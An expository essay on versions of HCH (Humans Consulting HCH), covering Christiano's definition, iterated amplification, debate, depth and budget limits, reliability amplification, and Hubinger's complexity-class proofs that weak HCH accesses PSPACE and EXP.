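# Versions of HCH (humans consulting HCH): weak, strong, with memory and with markets

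## What HCH is and how its versions are compared

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized process for answering questions. A human works on a question with access to a machine that answers any question as that same human would with the same machine. The process amounts to a tree of copies of one person, each of whom can hand parts of a problem to further copies. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), introduced HCH in January 2016 as a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. Researchers have since described several versions, some far more powerful than others and some with more ways to go wrong.

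### The definition

The set-up in Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* (2016) takes a few lines. A human, whom Christiano elsewhere names Hugh, has a question-answering machine. Hugh can put any question to it, and it replies exactly as Hugh would reply if he had the machine at hand. Write H for Hugh's way of answering. His answer depends on the question q and on the machine M that he consults, so H takes both as inputs, and the definition becomes

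$$M(q) = H(q, M) \quad \text{for every question } q.$$

M appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation is a condition that a machine either meets or fails, and it contains no instructions for building one. We get the tree by replacing the M on the right with a copy of Hugh, then replacing the machine that copy consults with further copies, and so on. A node is one human in the tree, working for a limited time on one question.

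Whether the tree ends depends on how Hugh handles questions. If he passes each question on unchanged, the tree goes on forever and no copy does any work. If he answers whatever he can alone, and otherwise asks only questions that are smaller than his own in some well-ordered sense, every branch ends.

Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* uses a chess example to show how much a good habit of this kind can achieve. Someone asks Hugh whether White wins from a certain position. If White is to move, Hugh asks the machine who wins after each legal move, and answers yes if any of the resulting positions is a win for White. If Black is to move, he answers yes only if all of them are. He recognizes checkmates himself. As long as he keeps track of the moves so that the game cannot loop, his answers are right for every position, by induction, although no copy of Hugh looks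 more than one move ahead. If the questions do loop, more than one machine can satisfy the equation, a problem that arises in the unlimited trees of weak HCH.

### What Christiano wanted it for

The earlier essay starts from the question of how someone with a very powerful prediction algorithm could build a machine that does what they want. A function J that returned the right answer to any question would be enough, because the machine could compute J("What should the machine do?") and then do it. Nobody knows how to write down "the right answer", so Christiano used his own considered judgment instead, meaning whatever he would answer after a few days of work with a computer, friends to talk to, experiments, and an oracle that instantly returns his considered judgment on any other question. A function J captures that judgment when further reflection, with J to consult, leaves all of its answers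 unchanged. This condition is the HCH equation in other notation. At least one such J exists by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, as long as its answers may be random.

HCH is appealing because it is precise. It specifies one particular person, a set amount of time, and a set format for questions and answers (in the early essay, files of at most a gigabyte). "What I would think if I were wiser" leaves almost everything open, including who does the thinking and for how long. Christiano called HCH "our best precisely specified model" for a human's enlightened judgment, but immediately added that it was pretty problematic and had few rivals.

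The essay contains a good argument against calling the result "enlightened". A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy, reached with an oracle that returns only more four-year-old judgment, would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. An adult with a few seconds per question would also do badly. Christiano replies that a capable adult with a few days is past some threshold, because the adult knows to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the reply. This seems right for chess, where the child would still play terribly and the adult would probably play perfectly. There is no comparable demonstration for political economy, so the claim remains a hope there.

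Nobody can run HCH, which would need a perfect copy of a person at every node. Iterated amplification is a training scheme that Christiano and others designed to approximate it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a model X starts by giving random answers. A human H takes a question, puts subquestions to X and combines the replies into an answer, and X is trained to predict that answer directly. At first X can learn only what H can answer alone. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those too, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say, without running the tree of copies. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hard-coded algorithm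 in place of the human. X learned almost as fast as it did when trained on the true answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled answers. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up the questions they care about.

### Three readings of HCH

People who argue about HCH often have different objects in mind. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, separates three.

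As a philosophical abstraction, HCH is a proposed definition of "enlightened judgment", so we can test it, like any definition, against cases where intuition is firm. Joe Collman's objection to a related scheme applies here. Suppose Hugh is thoroughly altruistic and somebody asks him a trivial question. He may decide that a cure for some cancer is the most valuable thing he can write down, and answer with that. This might make the world better, but it is a poor candidate for his enlightened answer to the question.

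HCH can also serve as an intermediate alignment scheme, a target for training. It is more concrete than coherent extrapolated volition (what a person would want if they had all the facts and enough time and self-knowledge) because it specifies who asks whom and what comes back. It is less concrete than iterated amplification, which includes a training procedure. Someone who reads HCH this way assumes the target is good and asks whether anyone can get close to it with a reasonable amount of resources. The research organization Ought worked on that problem by having groups of people answer questions in pieces, with each participant seeing a single step.

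The remaining way to read HCH is as a model of computation, like a Turing machine, whose basic operation is "have Hugh work on this for a while". To prove anything about it, a theorist must first replace Hugh with something mathematically tractable. The resulting theorems are about which problems the process can solve, but they leave out the human who made the process interesting.

Comparing versions of HCH requires more than one of these readings. Questions about how powerful a version is suit the reading of HCH as a model of computation, but asking whether the answers are still Hugh's makes little sense unless Hugh is a real person.

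### What separates the versions

Depth is the number of levels of consultation below the first question. Christiano's definition sets no limit on depth, but anyone who builds a tree has to cut it off somewhere, and the humans at the bottom then answer with no help. A budget is another way to keep the tree finite. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a scheme in which a human who asks a subquestion decides how much of their own budget it may use, and whatever it uses is subtracted from their total.

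Versions of HCH also differ in what a message may contain. In weak HCH, questions and answers are plain text of limited length. Weak HCH can't sort a list of a million items, to use Ought's example, because the list doesn't fit into the first question. Strong HCH solves this with pointers, which are short references that a node can open or pass on unread. A pointer can lead to a large body of data or to another copy of the human that someone has already consulted.

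The plain definition of HCH keeps no state after a consultation, so a later copy given the same question starts from scratch. In other versions, a node may continue a conversation with a copy it consulted before, or several nodes may read and change a shared memory. Stored state saves repeated work, but it also lets one node influence another without sending it a question or an answer.

Finally, something has to stand in for the perfect copy. Christiano defines three stand-ins:

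- HCH^P, for a prediction algorithm P, is P's prediction of what a human will say after consulting HCH^P.
- max-HCH^A, for a reinforcement learning algorithm A, is the output A gives when it tries to get the highest score from a human who has consulted max-HCH^A.
- HCH^market is a market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting that same market.

HCH^P has to predict what a real person would answer after consulting P's own outputs. People can check the prediction by having that person work on the question and comparing the answers. P's best guess about HCH, which is easily confused with HCH^P, would be a guess about a perfect tree that nobody can observe, so nobody could correct it. Christiano expected HCH^P to give worse predictions than such a guess would, but people could train it.

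### A yardstick for power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the usual way to compare the power of such schemes. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. To see what this could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and put no limit on the AI systems, so any limit on the scheme must come from the supervision.

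"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. The alternative is usually exponential growth, and the gap between them is enormous. For n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources that a solution takes:

| Class | Problems for which ... | Example |
|---|---|---|
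| P | an algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Can some choice of true and false for the variables make this logical formula true? |
| PSPACE | an algorithm finds the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Does the first player win this game of Go, given a limit on the number of turns? |
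| EXP | an algorithm finds the answer in exponential time | Does this program halt within k steps? (k in binary digits, so that a short question can name a huge k) |
| NEXP | every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Can these kinds of tile cover a k-by-k floor so that all edges match? (k again in binary) |
| R | some algorithm always stops with the right answer, with no bound on time or memory | Is this statement about whole numbers, with addition but no multiplication, true? |

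Each class contains the ones above it in the table. None of them includes the question of whether an arbitrary program ever halts, since no algorithm always answers it correctly.

Some of the classes on this ladder may turn out to be equal. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, but nobody has proved that it is smaller than NP, or even than PSPACE. Beliefs about the lower classes were challenged in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow any algorithm for problems like the formula question must be. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the hypothesis's two originators and one of its leading sceptics are helping to organize an independent review. A refutation would not by itself put the formula question in P, so the ladder would not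 change.

In these terms, Irving and colleagues describe a progression. If the polynomial-time human answers questions directly, the system solves problems in P. If a model proposes an answer with supporting evidence and the human only checks it, the system solves problems in NP. A debate with a polynomial number of turns solves problems in PSPACE. They stress that these are analogies and that they don't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. How much such results show about trained models and real people is still disputed.

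The same method works for HCH. Consider counting the primes below 2ⁿ, a problem that Irving and colleagues use for debate. Hugh cuts the range in half, asks the machine for the number of primes in each half, and adds the two replies. Each copy does the same with its own half. After n cuts a range holds a single number, and the Hugh at that node tests whether it is prime. No copy does anything harder than one addition or one primality test. Yet for n = 100 the tree has about 10³⁰ nodes at the bottom, so the process as a whole carries out a computation that no single human could begin to finish. (To make it a yes-or-no problem, ask whether there are more than k primes below 2ⁿ.)

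Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, turned this into a general test in two posts, the later of which is *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). He makes three assumptions. The human H is a polynomial-time algorithm. H can query the model M, and a query takes H only as long as writing the question and reading the reply, however much computation M does. Finally, M is optimal, meaning that training has brought its error as low as the training objective allows. For HCH, M is trained to predict what H says with M's help, so an optimal M satisfies M(q) = H(q, M) exactly.

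A scheme then accesses a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, some polynomial-time strategy for H makes every optimal model answer every instance of the problem correctly. H may use a different strategy for each problem. The definition requires every optimal model to be correct because training might find any of them. A proof that a version accesses a class gives only a lower bound on its power, so the version may also be able to solve problems outside the class.

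"Accesses" does not imply that the human can verify the answer. In the prime-counting tree, the Hugh at the top receives two numbers and adds them. He cannot check either number without counting the primes himself, and if the machine's count for the lower half is off by one, so is his total. The result guarantees only that a machine which satisfies the equation everywhere never makes such an error. To trust the total, Hugh has to be confident that training reached the optimum, and he cannot learn that from his exchange with the machine.

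Theorists still use this yardstick, and recent work relaxes or refines its assumptions one at a time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) keeps the unbounded debaters and the polynomial-time judge but also counts how much of the judge's attention a debate takes. It shows that a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object that debate works only if one of the two debaters argues for the truth. Their alternative needs no honest model, because the checker can reset the model to an earlier state and question it again without it remembering the earlier questions. It covers only computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the outside judgments feeding into them are wrong. This excludes an exact count of primes, because one wrong judgment changes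 the total. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops Hubinger's assumption that the human, H, never makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

### The question about risk

The comparison covers both how powerful each version is and whether the whole system still reflects the human's judgment. It might not, even though every node is Hugh, because each Hugh sees only a small piece of the work and acts on replies that he mostly can't check.

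Suppose Hugh wants the best plan for getting to the moon. He can have his copies go through a huge number of plans, compare them in pairs and pass the winners upward. The plan that reaches the top is the one that looked best to Hugh in each comparison. It may be the best plan, or it may only look better than the others, and the more plans the search covers, the more likely it is to include a misleading one. *Implementing our considered judgment* discusses this danger and lists precautions. Hugh can ask whether reading an answer would lead him into a mistake. He can also run the same comparison in several ways to see whether the results agree, or proceed very slowly and split the work into smaller pieces.

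Each precaution has a drawback. If Hugh considers only plans of a kind he already understands, he is hard to fool, but he will miss any good plan of another kind. Christiano wrote in his 2016 post that a more cautious human makes the system weaker but more likely to serve that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent human can have a system that is both powerful and likely to serve those interests. He was sure only of an upper limit on capability, which is that none of the trainable versions can outdo the predictor, learner or market participants inside it. He guessed that max-HCH^A could probably match what it was built from, and he was much less confident about HCH^P and HCH^market.

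Complexity results can't capture this trade-off. In the proofs, H follows a fixed strategy that specifies in advance which replies matter and what to do with them. H ignores everything else, and loses nothing by being as guarded as possible. Nobody has such a strategy for getting to the moon, so Hugh has to decide as he goes which replies to let change his mind.

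## Trees with a fixed number of levels

The simplest way to make sure that a tree of consultations ends is to decide beforehand how many levels it may have. Write HCH₀ for the unaided human, and define each deeper version from the one before it:

$$\text{HCH}_0(q) = H(q, \text{no machine}), \qquad \text{HCH}_d(q) = H(q, \text{HCH}_{d-1}) \quad \text{for } d \ge 1.$$

HCH₀ is Hugh answering alone, HCH₁ is Hugh with a machine that answers as he would alone, HCH₂ is Hugh with HCH₁ to consult, and so on. Unlike in M(q) = H(q, M), no version is defined in terms of itself, so we can start from HCH₀ and work upward, and how Hugh answers questions determines every answer.

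In the comments on *Humans consulting HCH*, Richard Kennaway asked how the last copy can do anything different if every copy is a perfect imitation of the one above. The recipe also resolves this puzzle, because the last copy in HCH_d has no machine and has to answer alone. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, suggests building the trainable version HCH^P in the same way. The predictor P first learns to imitate the unaided human, and each further level requires another round of training.

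### Budgets and a worked example

Ought limits the number of human calls instead of the number of levels. In its notation, f(x, n) is a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to a human, each lasting 15 minutes. The n calls can form a single chain of n people, one person with n − 1 direct helpers, or anything in between. An easy branch can therefore stop early and leave its calls to a harder one, whereas a depth limit cuts every branch off at the same level. However, Hugh must guess how many calls a subquestion will need before anyone has worked on it.

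Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?", with 300 × 5019 as one of the subquestions. One way to complete the split over two levels is this:

- 351 × 5019
  - 300 × 5019
    - 3 × 5019 = 15,057
  - 51 × 5019
    - 50 × 5019 = 250,950
    - 1 × 5019 = 5,019

The Hugh asked for 300 × 5019 appends two zeros to the reply he gets and returns 1,505,700. The Hugh asked for 51 × 5019 adds his two replies and returns 255,969. The top Hugh adds these results and answers 1,761,669. Each Hugh sees only a workspace with his own question, the subquestions he has asked and their answers, so the copy who multiplies 5019 by 3 doesn't know that the original problem is 351 × 5019. If the top Hugh starts with ten calls, he uses one himself and might allow four for each subquestion. The first branch uses two of its calls and returns two, and the second uses three and returns one, so the whole calculation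 uses six.

The example assumes that subquestions take no time. If they took time, the entire tree would have to finish within the top Hugh's 15 minutes, which would make it of little use. With real people, someone could stop Hugh's clock while he waits, but this gives him extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and also bring in a new person after each reply. The new person doesn't know what the last one was thinking, so the workspace has to contain enough notes for them to continue.

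### A billion days of work

A commenter who writes as cousin_it asked Christiano what a tree could do if each person had one day and ten queries and there were ten levels in total. Counting the person at the top as the first level, the number of nodes is

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^9 = 1{,}111{,}111{,}111.$$

That is about three million years of work. Nine-tenths of it happens at the lowest level, where people have no help at all.

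Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if messages could contain pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical person in the tree would be doing with their day. That is the right question, but the thread ends there. No copy has time to learn the subject, so the guess can be right only if people can use results from a theory that none of them understands, and the number of nodes is no evidence that they can.

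### How depth determines power

If Hugh is an idealized polynomial-time human, a tree whose number of levels doesn't depend on the length of the question lets him solve only problems in P, all of which he could already solve alone. Suppose he takes at most n² steps on a question of length n, and messages are no longer than n. He then has time to ask at most n² subquestions, so a tree with three levels below the top has at most n⁶ nodes in its lowest level. With d levels below the top, the figure is n²ᵈ, which is still a fixed power of n. If messages grow by a polynomial factor from one level to the next, the powers are larger but still fixed. An ordinary algorithm could therefore do the work of every node in polynomial time.

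Multiplying the work by a constant doesn't affect whether a problem is in P, even if the constant turns one day of work into a billion days. The result only rules out a tree of fixed depth that can keep up with the work required as questions get longer.

The number of levels can instead grow as a polynomial in the length of the question. The standard test problem is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula is a statement about true-or-false variables, each introduced by "there is" or "for every", such as "For every x there is a y such that x and y differ". Hugh removes the first variable and asks two questions, one with the variable set to true and one with it set to false. If the variable came with "there is", he answers yes when at least one reply is yes. If it came with "for every", he answers yes only when both replies are yes. Once no variables are left,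 he works out the formula himself.

In the example, the top Hugh first asks whether there is a y that differs from "true". The copy with this question asks about y = true and gets a no, then asks about y = false and gets a yes, so he answers yes. The copy asked about x = false also answers yes, so the top Hugh answers yes. If the order of the quantifiers is swapped, giving "there is a y such that for every x they differ", the same procedure gives no, because each y a copy tries matches one value of x.

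A formula with m variables needs m levels below the top, and each copy's task is easy. A polynomial-time algorithm can rewrite any problem in PSPACE as a quantified formula of polynomial length. Hugh does this rewriting first, so trees of polynomial depth can solve every problem in PSPACE.

Hubinger's earlier post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, reaches PSPACE with a different proof, which would not work under a polynomial depth limit. In that proof, each copy carries out one step of a Turing machine and passes the updated memory to a single further copy. A machine with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, so the chain of copies can be exponentially long. The formula strategy branches instead, so it can reach PSPACE with a shallow tree.

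Trees of polynomial depth can't solve problems outside PSPACE, as long as messages stay polynomial in length. This is because one computer can simulate the whole tree depth-first. It runs the top Hugh until he asks something, saves his workspace, and turns to the subquestion. When the answer arrives, the computer erases everything below that point and keeps only the reply. It therefore stores only the workspaces on a single path from the top to the current node. For a formula with 100 variables, the tree has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ nodes, but the computer never stores more than 101 workspaces. The simulation takes exponential time but uses only polynomial memory, which PSPACE allows.

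Irving and colleagues use this fact to compare amplification with debate, which also reaches PSPACE. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* shows that text-only trees reach EXP when they have no depth limit.

### Guesses at the bottom

In the proofs, Hugh has as many levels as his strategy needs. If the tree is too shallow, the lowest copies have to answer questions that they would normally split further. Suppose Hugh again counts the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, but with only ten levels of halving. Each of the 1,024 copies at the bottom then gets a range of about 10²⁷ numbers. Hugh knows that roughly one number in 69 near 2¹⁰⁰ is prime, so he can give a decent estimate, but he can't count the primes exactly. Similarly, a ten-level tree for chess looks ten moves ahead and then relies on Hugh's unaided impression of the position.

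If the lowest copies label their answers as estimates, or say that they are stuck, the copies above can take this into account. A guess presented as a fact looks to them like any other answer.

Some questions also stop splitting before the levels run out. Christiano and colleagues sketch how one might compare two designds for a city's transit system. The cost of each design raises the question of how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, which leads to interest rates, returns on other uses of the money and, finally, how much we prefer to have things sooner. More copies wouldn't make this last judgment any easier, and it should be Hugh's because it is a value judgment.

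### Errors on the way up

Larger trees also have more places for something to go wrong. A tree with two subquestions per node and ten levels in total has 1,023 nodes. If each is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36.$$

In the tree with a billion nodes, the same rate would produce over a million errors. Whether an error matters depends on how the copies combine their answers. In a count of primes, every wrong figure changes the total unless another cancels it. When the question is whether something exists, a mistaken no does no harm if the other branch correctly returns yes, but the copies above pass a mistaken yes up the tree.

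Christiano's reply, from 2016, is reliability amplification, a procedure for turning an agent that usually works into one that fails much less often. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives an example of why this is needed. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time, and any one failure spoils the result, a combination of ten of its decisions goes wrong 9.6% of the time.

In Christiano's version, three copies of the agent discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the procedure picks randomly from those with the most approvals. If two sound copies can always recognize a good answer and agree on it, the group fails only when at least two copies fail. If each copy fails with probability ε, the probability of this is about 3ε². At a failure rate of 0.1% per copy, the group fails about three times in a million, and the chance that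 all 1,023 positions in the tree are right rises from 36% to 99.7%.

Voting must reduce the error rate by more than combining decisions increases it. If every round combines ten decisions and then takes a vote among three such combinations, the break-even point is a failure rate of roughly one in 300. An agent becomes more reliable with each round if its initial failure rate is below this, and less reliable if it is above.

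The favourable arithmetic relies on assumptions that usually hold for redundant computers but not for Hugh. Redundant computers are all meant to produce the same output, so a majority is easy to find, but Hugh's questions may have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't recognize each other's as good, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%. The discussion also uses time that each copy could have spent on the question, and a faulty copy that is much cleverer than the other two may persuade them to accept its answer.

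The assumption that errors are independent seems to me the weakest. The three voters are copies of one person and share his blind spots, so a unanimous vote on a question that falls in one is no evidence that the answer is right. Even if their errors were independent, on a question that Hugh gets wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three attempts would be wrong about 65% of the time. Christiano doesn't claim to have solved this. He thought it plausible that the gains could exceed the losses, and accepted that if they didn't, cascading failures could be fatal to the approach.

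### Experiments with splitting

In the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, a hard-coded stand-in for the human split each question only once. The model X replaced everything below the first level, so depth built up during training without the experiments ever running a deep tree.

In one task, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the system must work out where a given item ends up after k applications of the rule. To answer for k = 32, the stand-in asks X where the item is after 16 applications, then asks where that item goes after 16 more. For k = 2 or 3 the stand-in needs no help from X, and every doubling of k adds a level. Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for each depth. X was always somewhat less accurate than the combined system it was learning from. The combined system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level down, because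 it needed several correct replies at once. Errors therefore accumulated with depth in a real training run, but mildly enough that X still learned the task.

In the split for finding distances in a network, the stand-in checked that a suggested next point on the path was adjacent to the current one before using it. If X's suggestions were inconsistent, the stand-in could return a question mark instead of an answer. Such checks take much less work than a three-way vote, but someone has to know what to test.

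Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrated splits than the 6,000 to 24,000 that each toy task took. They also pointed out that a split doesn't have to be efficient to be useful for training, because X can learn from ten copies that together do even slightly better than one. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and said that later versions would probably use feedback from actual people.

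Language models have since let researchers try splitting tasks in plain English, without training a model for each one. EleutherAI, an open research group, wrote prompts that take a model through nested functions, where h requires two values of g and each of those requires two values of f. The depth is set in advance and every step has a checkable answer, so the task tests whether a model can follow a given split, not whether it can find a good one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists iterated amplification as a candidate method.

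A primer by Ought contains a recipe in which a language model writes subquestions, answers them and uses those answers to answer the original question, repeating the process down to a chosen depth. Its exercises vary this design. One shows each node the questions above its own. Another has the model ask its subquestions one after another, which is slower than asking them all at once but lets early answers shape later questions. A third lets the model decide whether to answer a question or split it again, and has the reader check how deep the model goes on different questions without a depth limit.

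## Weak HCH: text-only trees without a depth limit

Weak HCH limits the length of its plain-text messages but not the depth of the tree. A copy of the human can ask as many subquestions as he has time for.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger writes the equation M(q) = H(q, M) as a training problem. M assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log \Pr(M \text{ gives the answer } H(q, M) \text{ to } q)\big].$$

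The loss is zero only if M gives Hugh's answer with certainty on every question that can come up in training. Hubinger assumes that every string has some chance of coming up, so a model with zero loss satisfies the equation for every string. This is a demanding idealization, because there are infinitely many strings and an error on a rare one adds almost nothing to the loss.

### Passing on the whole tape

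In Hubinger's proofs, Hugh and his copies carry out the steps of a Turing machine. Such a machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that rests on one cell, and a finite list of states. At each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules. The matching rule determines what to write in the cell, which way to move the head, and which state comes next.

A toy machine with three working states is enough to follow both proofs:

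| State | Symbol under the head | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| B | blank | 1 | left | C |
| C | 0 | 0 | stay | accept |
| C | 1 | 1 | stay | reject |

It starts in state A on a tape with a single 1, and accepts after three steps (parentheses mark the head's cell):

| Steps taken | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | (1) blank |
| 1 | B | 0 (blank) |
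| 2 | C | (0) 1 |
| 3 | accept | (0) 1 |

In Hubinger's first proof, from 16 July 2020, a question describes the machine's entire situation: its state, the symbol under the head, and everything on the tape to the left and right of the head. The copy who receives the question works out the machine's next step. If the machine accepts or rejects, he returns that as his answer. Otherwise he asks one more copy about the new situation and returns the reply unchanged.

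For the toy machine, the top Hugh asks a first copy about state A with the head on a 1. The first copy asks a second about state B with the head on a blank cell and a 0 to its left. The second asks a third about state C with the head on a 0 and a 1 to its right. The third copy looks up the rule and answers "accept", which the other copies pass back to the top Hugh. The process takes four people.

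Induction on the number of steps left proves that this works for any machine that halts. A copy whose machine is about to halt answers correctly because he sees the result himself, and every other copy answers correctly if the copy below him does. Each copy spends nearly all his time copying out the tape, since looking up a rule takes almost no time. If the machine needs only polynomial memory, the tape fits in a message of polynomial length, so weak HCH accesses PSPACE.

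Message length limits the tree, because a machine that runs for exponentially many steps may fill exponentially many cells, and no copy of the human could write them all down.

### Asking about one cell at a time

Six days later, Hubinger published a stronger result, crediting the mathematician Sam Eisenstat with help on part of the proof. It avoids describing the whole tape by using two types of question about a problem p:

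- "p : i" asks for the machine's state after i steps, and the symbol under its head.
- "p : i : j" asks for the symbol j cells to the right of the head after i steps. A negative j means a cell to the left.

To answer p : i, Hugh asks for the state and symbol one step earlier, and for the symbols on either side of the head at that time. He then looks up the rule, which gives him the new state and the direction the head moved, so he knows which symbol is under it now.

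To answer p : i : j, Hugh asks for the earlier state and symbol and works out the head's movement h, which is −1, 0 or 1. The cell that is now j cells from the head was j + h cells from it before. If j + h isn't zero, the step didn't change that cell, so he asks for its earlier content. If j + h is zero, the head was on that cell, which now holds the symbol the machine just wrote.

Finally, the top Hugh has to decide which step to ask about. For a problem in EXP, he can compute a number of steps by which the machine must have halted, and he asks for the state at that step. If the machine halted earlier, it has stayed in the same state since.

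Here are the main questions for the toy machine, from the top down:

| Question | Replies Hugh receives | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| p | after 3 steps: accept, 0 | accept |
| p : 3 | after 2 steps: C, 0; left of the head: blank; right: 1 | accept, 0 |
| p : 2 | after 1 step: B, blank; left: 0; right: blank | C, 0, because the head moves left |
| p : 1 : −1 | at the start: A, 1 | 0, because the head wrote a 0 here and moved right |
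| p : 1 | at the start: A, 1; left: blank; right: blank | B, blank |

Hubinger's printed strategy has a slip: when j + h is zero, it returns the symbol that was in the cell before the machine wrote there. For p : 1 : −1 that would be 1, and the toy machine would reject. The strategy also treats every cell of the starting tape as blank. Both problems are easy to fix, since Hugh can find the written symbol in the rule and read the starting tape from the problem, so the result still holds.

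A step number takes much less space to write down than the contents of a tape. A machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps may use about 10³⁰ cells, but 31 digits are enough to name any one of its steps or positions. In general, a number exponential in n has only polynomially many digits. So every question fits into a short message, each copy does a small amount of work, and weak HCH accesses EXP.

The tape exists only as the answers that copies would give about single cells, rather than as a piece of text. Copies can work out these answers from the rules. This doesn't help with Ought's list of a million items, because a copy asked for item 500,000 has no rule for working it out.

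A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* had sketched much the same argument with fixed positions and questions such as "Does cell x have value y at time t?" Hubinger replied that he had understated what amplification could do and was already preparing his own version of the argument.

The result also holds for approval-based amplification, where M is trained on scores from Hugh rather than to imitate him. In Hubinger's version, Hugh works out his own answer with M's help, then scores M's answer by how close it is to his. The best possible M gives the same answers as it does under imitation, and Hugh can compare the two answers in polynomial time because both are short.

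### Why capped messages stop at EXP

Hubinger's proofs show only that weak HCH can do at least this much. An upper bound follows from counting the questions. Suppose no message anywhere in the tree may be longer than ℓ bits, where ℓ is a polynomial in the length of the first question, and that each copy's time has a similar limit. There are then only

$$N = 2^{\ell+1} - 1$$

possible questions, although the tree may contain far more nodes.

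The toy machine's tree has 25 nodes but only 13 different questions, because several copies ask about the same early cells. For a run of 1,000 steps, the tree has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes, or about 10³⁰¹, but only about a million different questions.

An ordinary computer can exploit this by keeping a table with one entry for each possible question. In each sweep, it simulates Hugh on every question whose entry is blank, with the table in place of his machine. If he asks a question whose entry is still blank, the computer moves on. If he gets all the replies he needs, it records his answer. Once a sweep adds nothing new, further sweeps won't either, so the computer needs at most about N sweeps of at most N questions each. The total time is at most about N² times a polynomial, which is still exponential. If every chain of subquestions ends in one that Hugh answers alone, this procedure fills in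 every entry that the first question depends on. With such strategies, weak HCH with capped messages can solve exactly the problems in EXP.

The count also limits useful depth. A path down the tree longer than N must contain some question twice. The later copy does the same thing as the earlier one, so the path repeats forever. "Unlimited" depth in capped weak HCH therefore amounts to exponential depth.

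Textbook results on alternating machines give the same classes. An alternating machine can split into several copies at any step. At some splits it accepts if any copy accepts, and at others only if all of them do. With polynomial time such machines solve the problems in PSPACE, and with polynomial memory those in EXP. In a tree of Hughs, depth plays the part of time and message length the part of memory. If messages have polynomial length, the possibilities are:

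| Depth of the tree | Each copy asks at most one subquestion | Each copy may ask several |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | P | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | PSPACE | EXP |

Hubinger's first strategy belongs in the middle column because each copy consults only one other. His second strategy gets its power from branching.

The table-filling argument fails if questions lead back to themselves, because the computer then leaves those entries blank. Someone who guessed a complete table could still check in exponential time that it satisfies the equation, but finding such a table is the kind of search that defines NEXP. The upper bound of EXP therefore covers only strategies without circular questions.

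### What happens if messages can grow

Hubinger allows questions and answers to be any finite strings, but adds that a polynomial-time human can produce only answers of polynomial length. The EXP bound depends on which question's length the polynomial is measured in. If it is the first question's, the cap on message length applies to the whole tree and the bound holds. If each copy may take time polynomial in the length of his own question, messages can grow from one level to the next.

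The bound disappears if each message can be slightly longer than the last. In Hubinger's first strategy, each step lengthens the tape by at most one cell, so each copy only has to look up a rule and write out a message barely longer than the one he received. Over enough levels, the messages can become as long as any halting machine needs. The tree can therefore solve every problem in R using only plain text, and R is the class that Hubinger proves for strong HCH.

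Hubinger's proof for market making, a related scheme, explicitly has the human return an empty answer if he receives an input too long for him to read. The same rule in weak HCH would enforce the cap.

With actual people, the cap on message length would be a fixed number, like the gigabyte in Christiano's early essay. HCH would then be a finite table of questions and answers, with about 2 to the power of eight billion possible questions. Complexity classes concern what happens as questions get longer, so none of them describes a single finite table. The results apply to a family of trees in which Hugh gets more time and longer messages as the first question grows.

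### When the equation has several solutions

Without a depth limit, Hugh's way of answering may no longer determine every answer. If he passes every question on unchanged, the equation becomes M(q) = M(q), which every machine satisfies.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gives a less obvious case in the comments on Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020). Hugh is asked for 100 + 100 and has a budget of three people, including himself. He asks a copy for 2 × 100, and that copy asks another for 100 + 100. The last copy has no budget left and answers 150. The other two trust this reply, so the final answer is 150. Nobody notices that the third question repeats the first, because they can't see the questions above their own.

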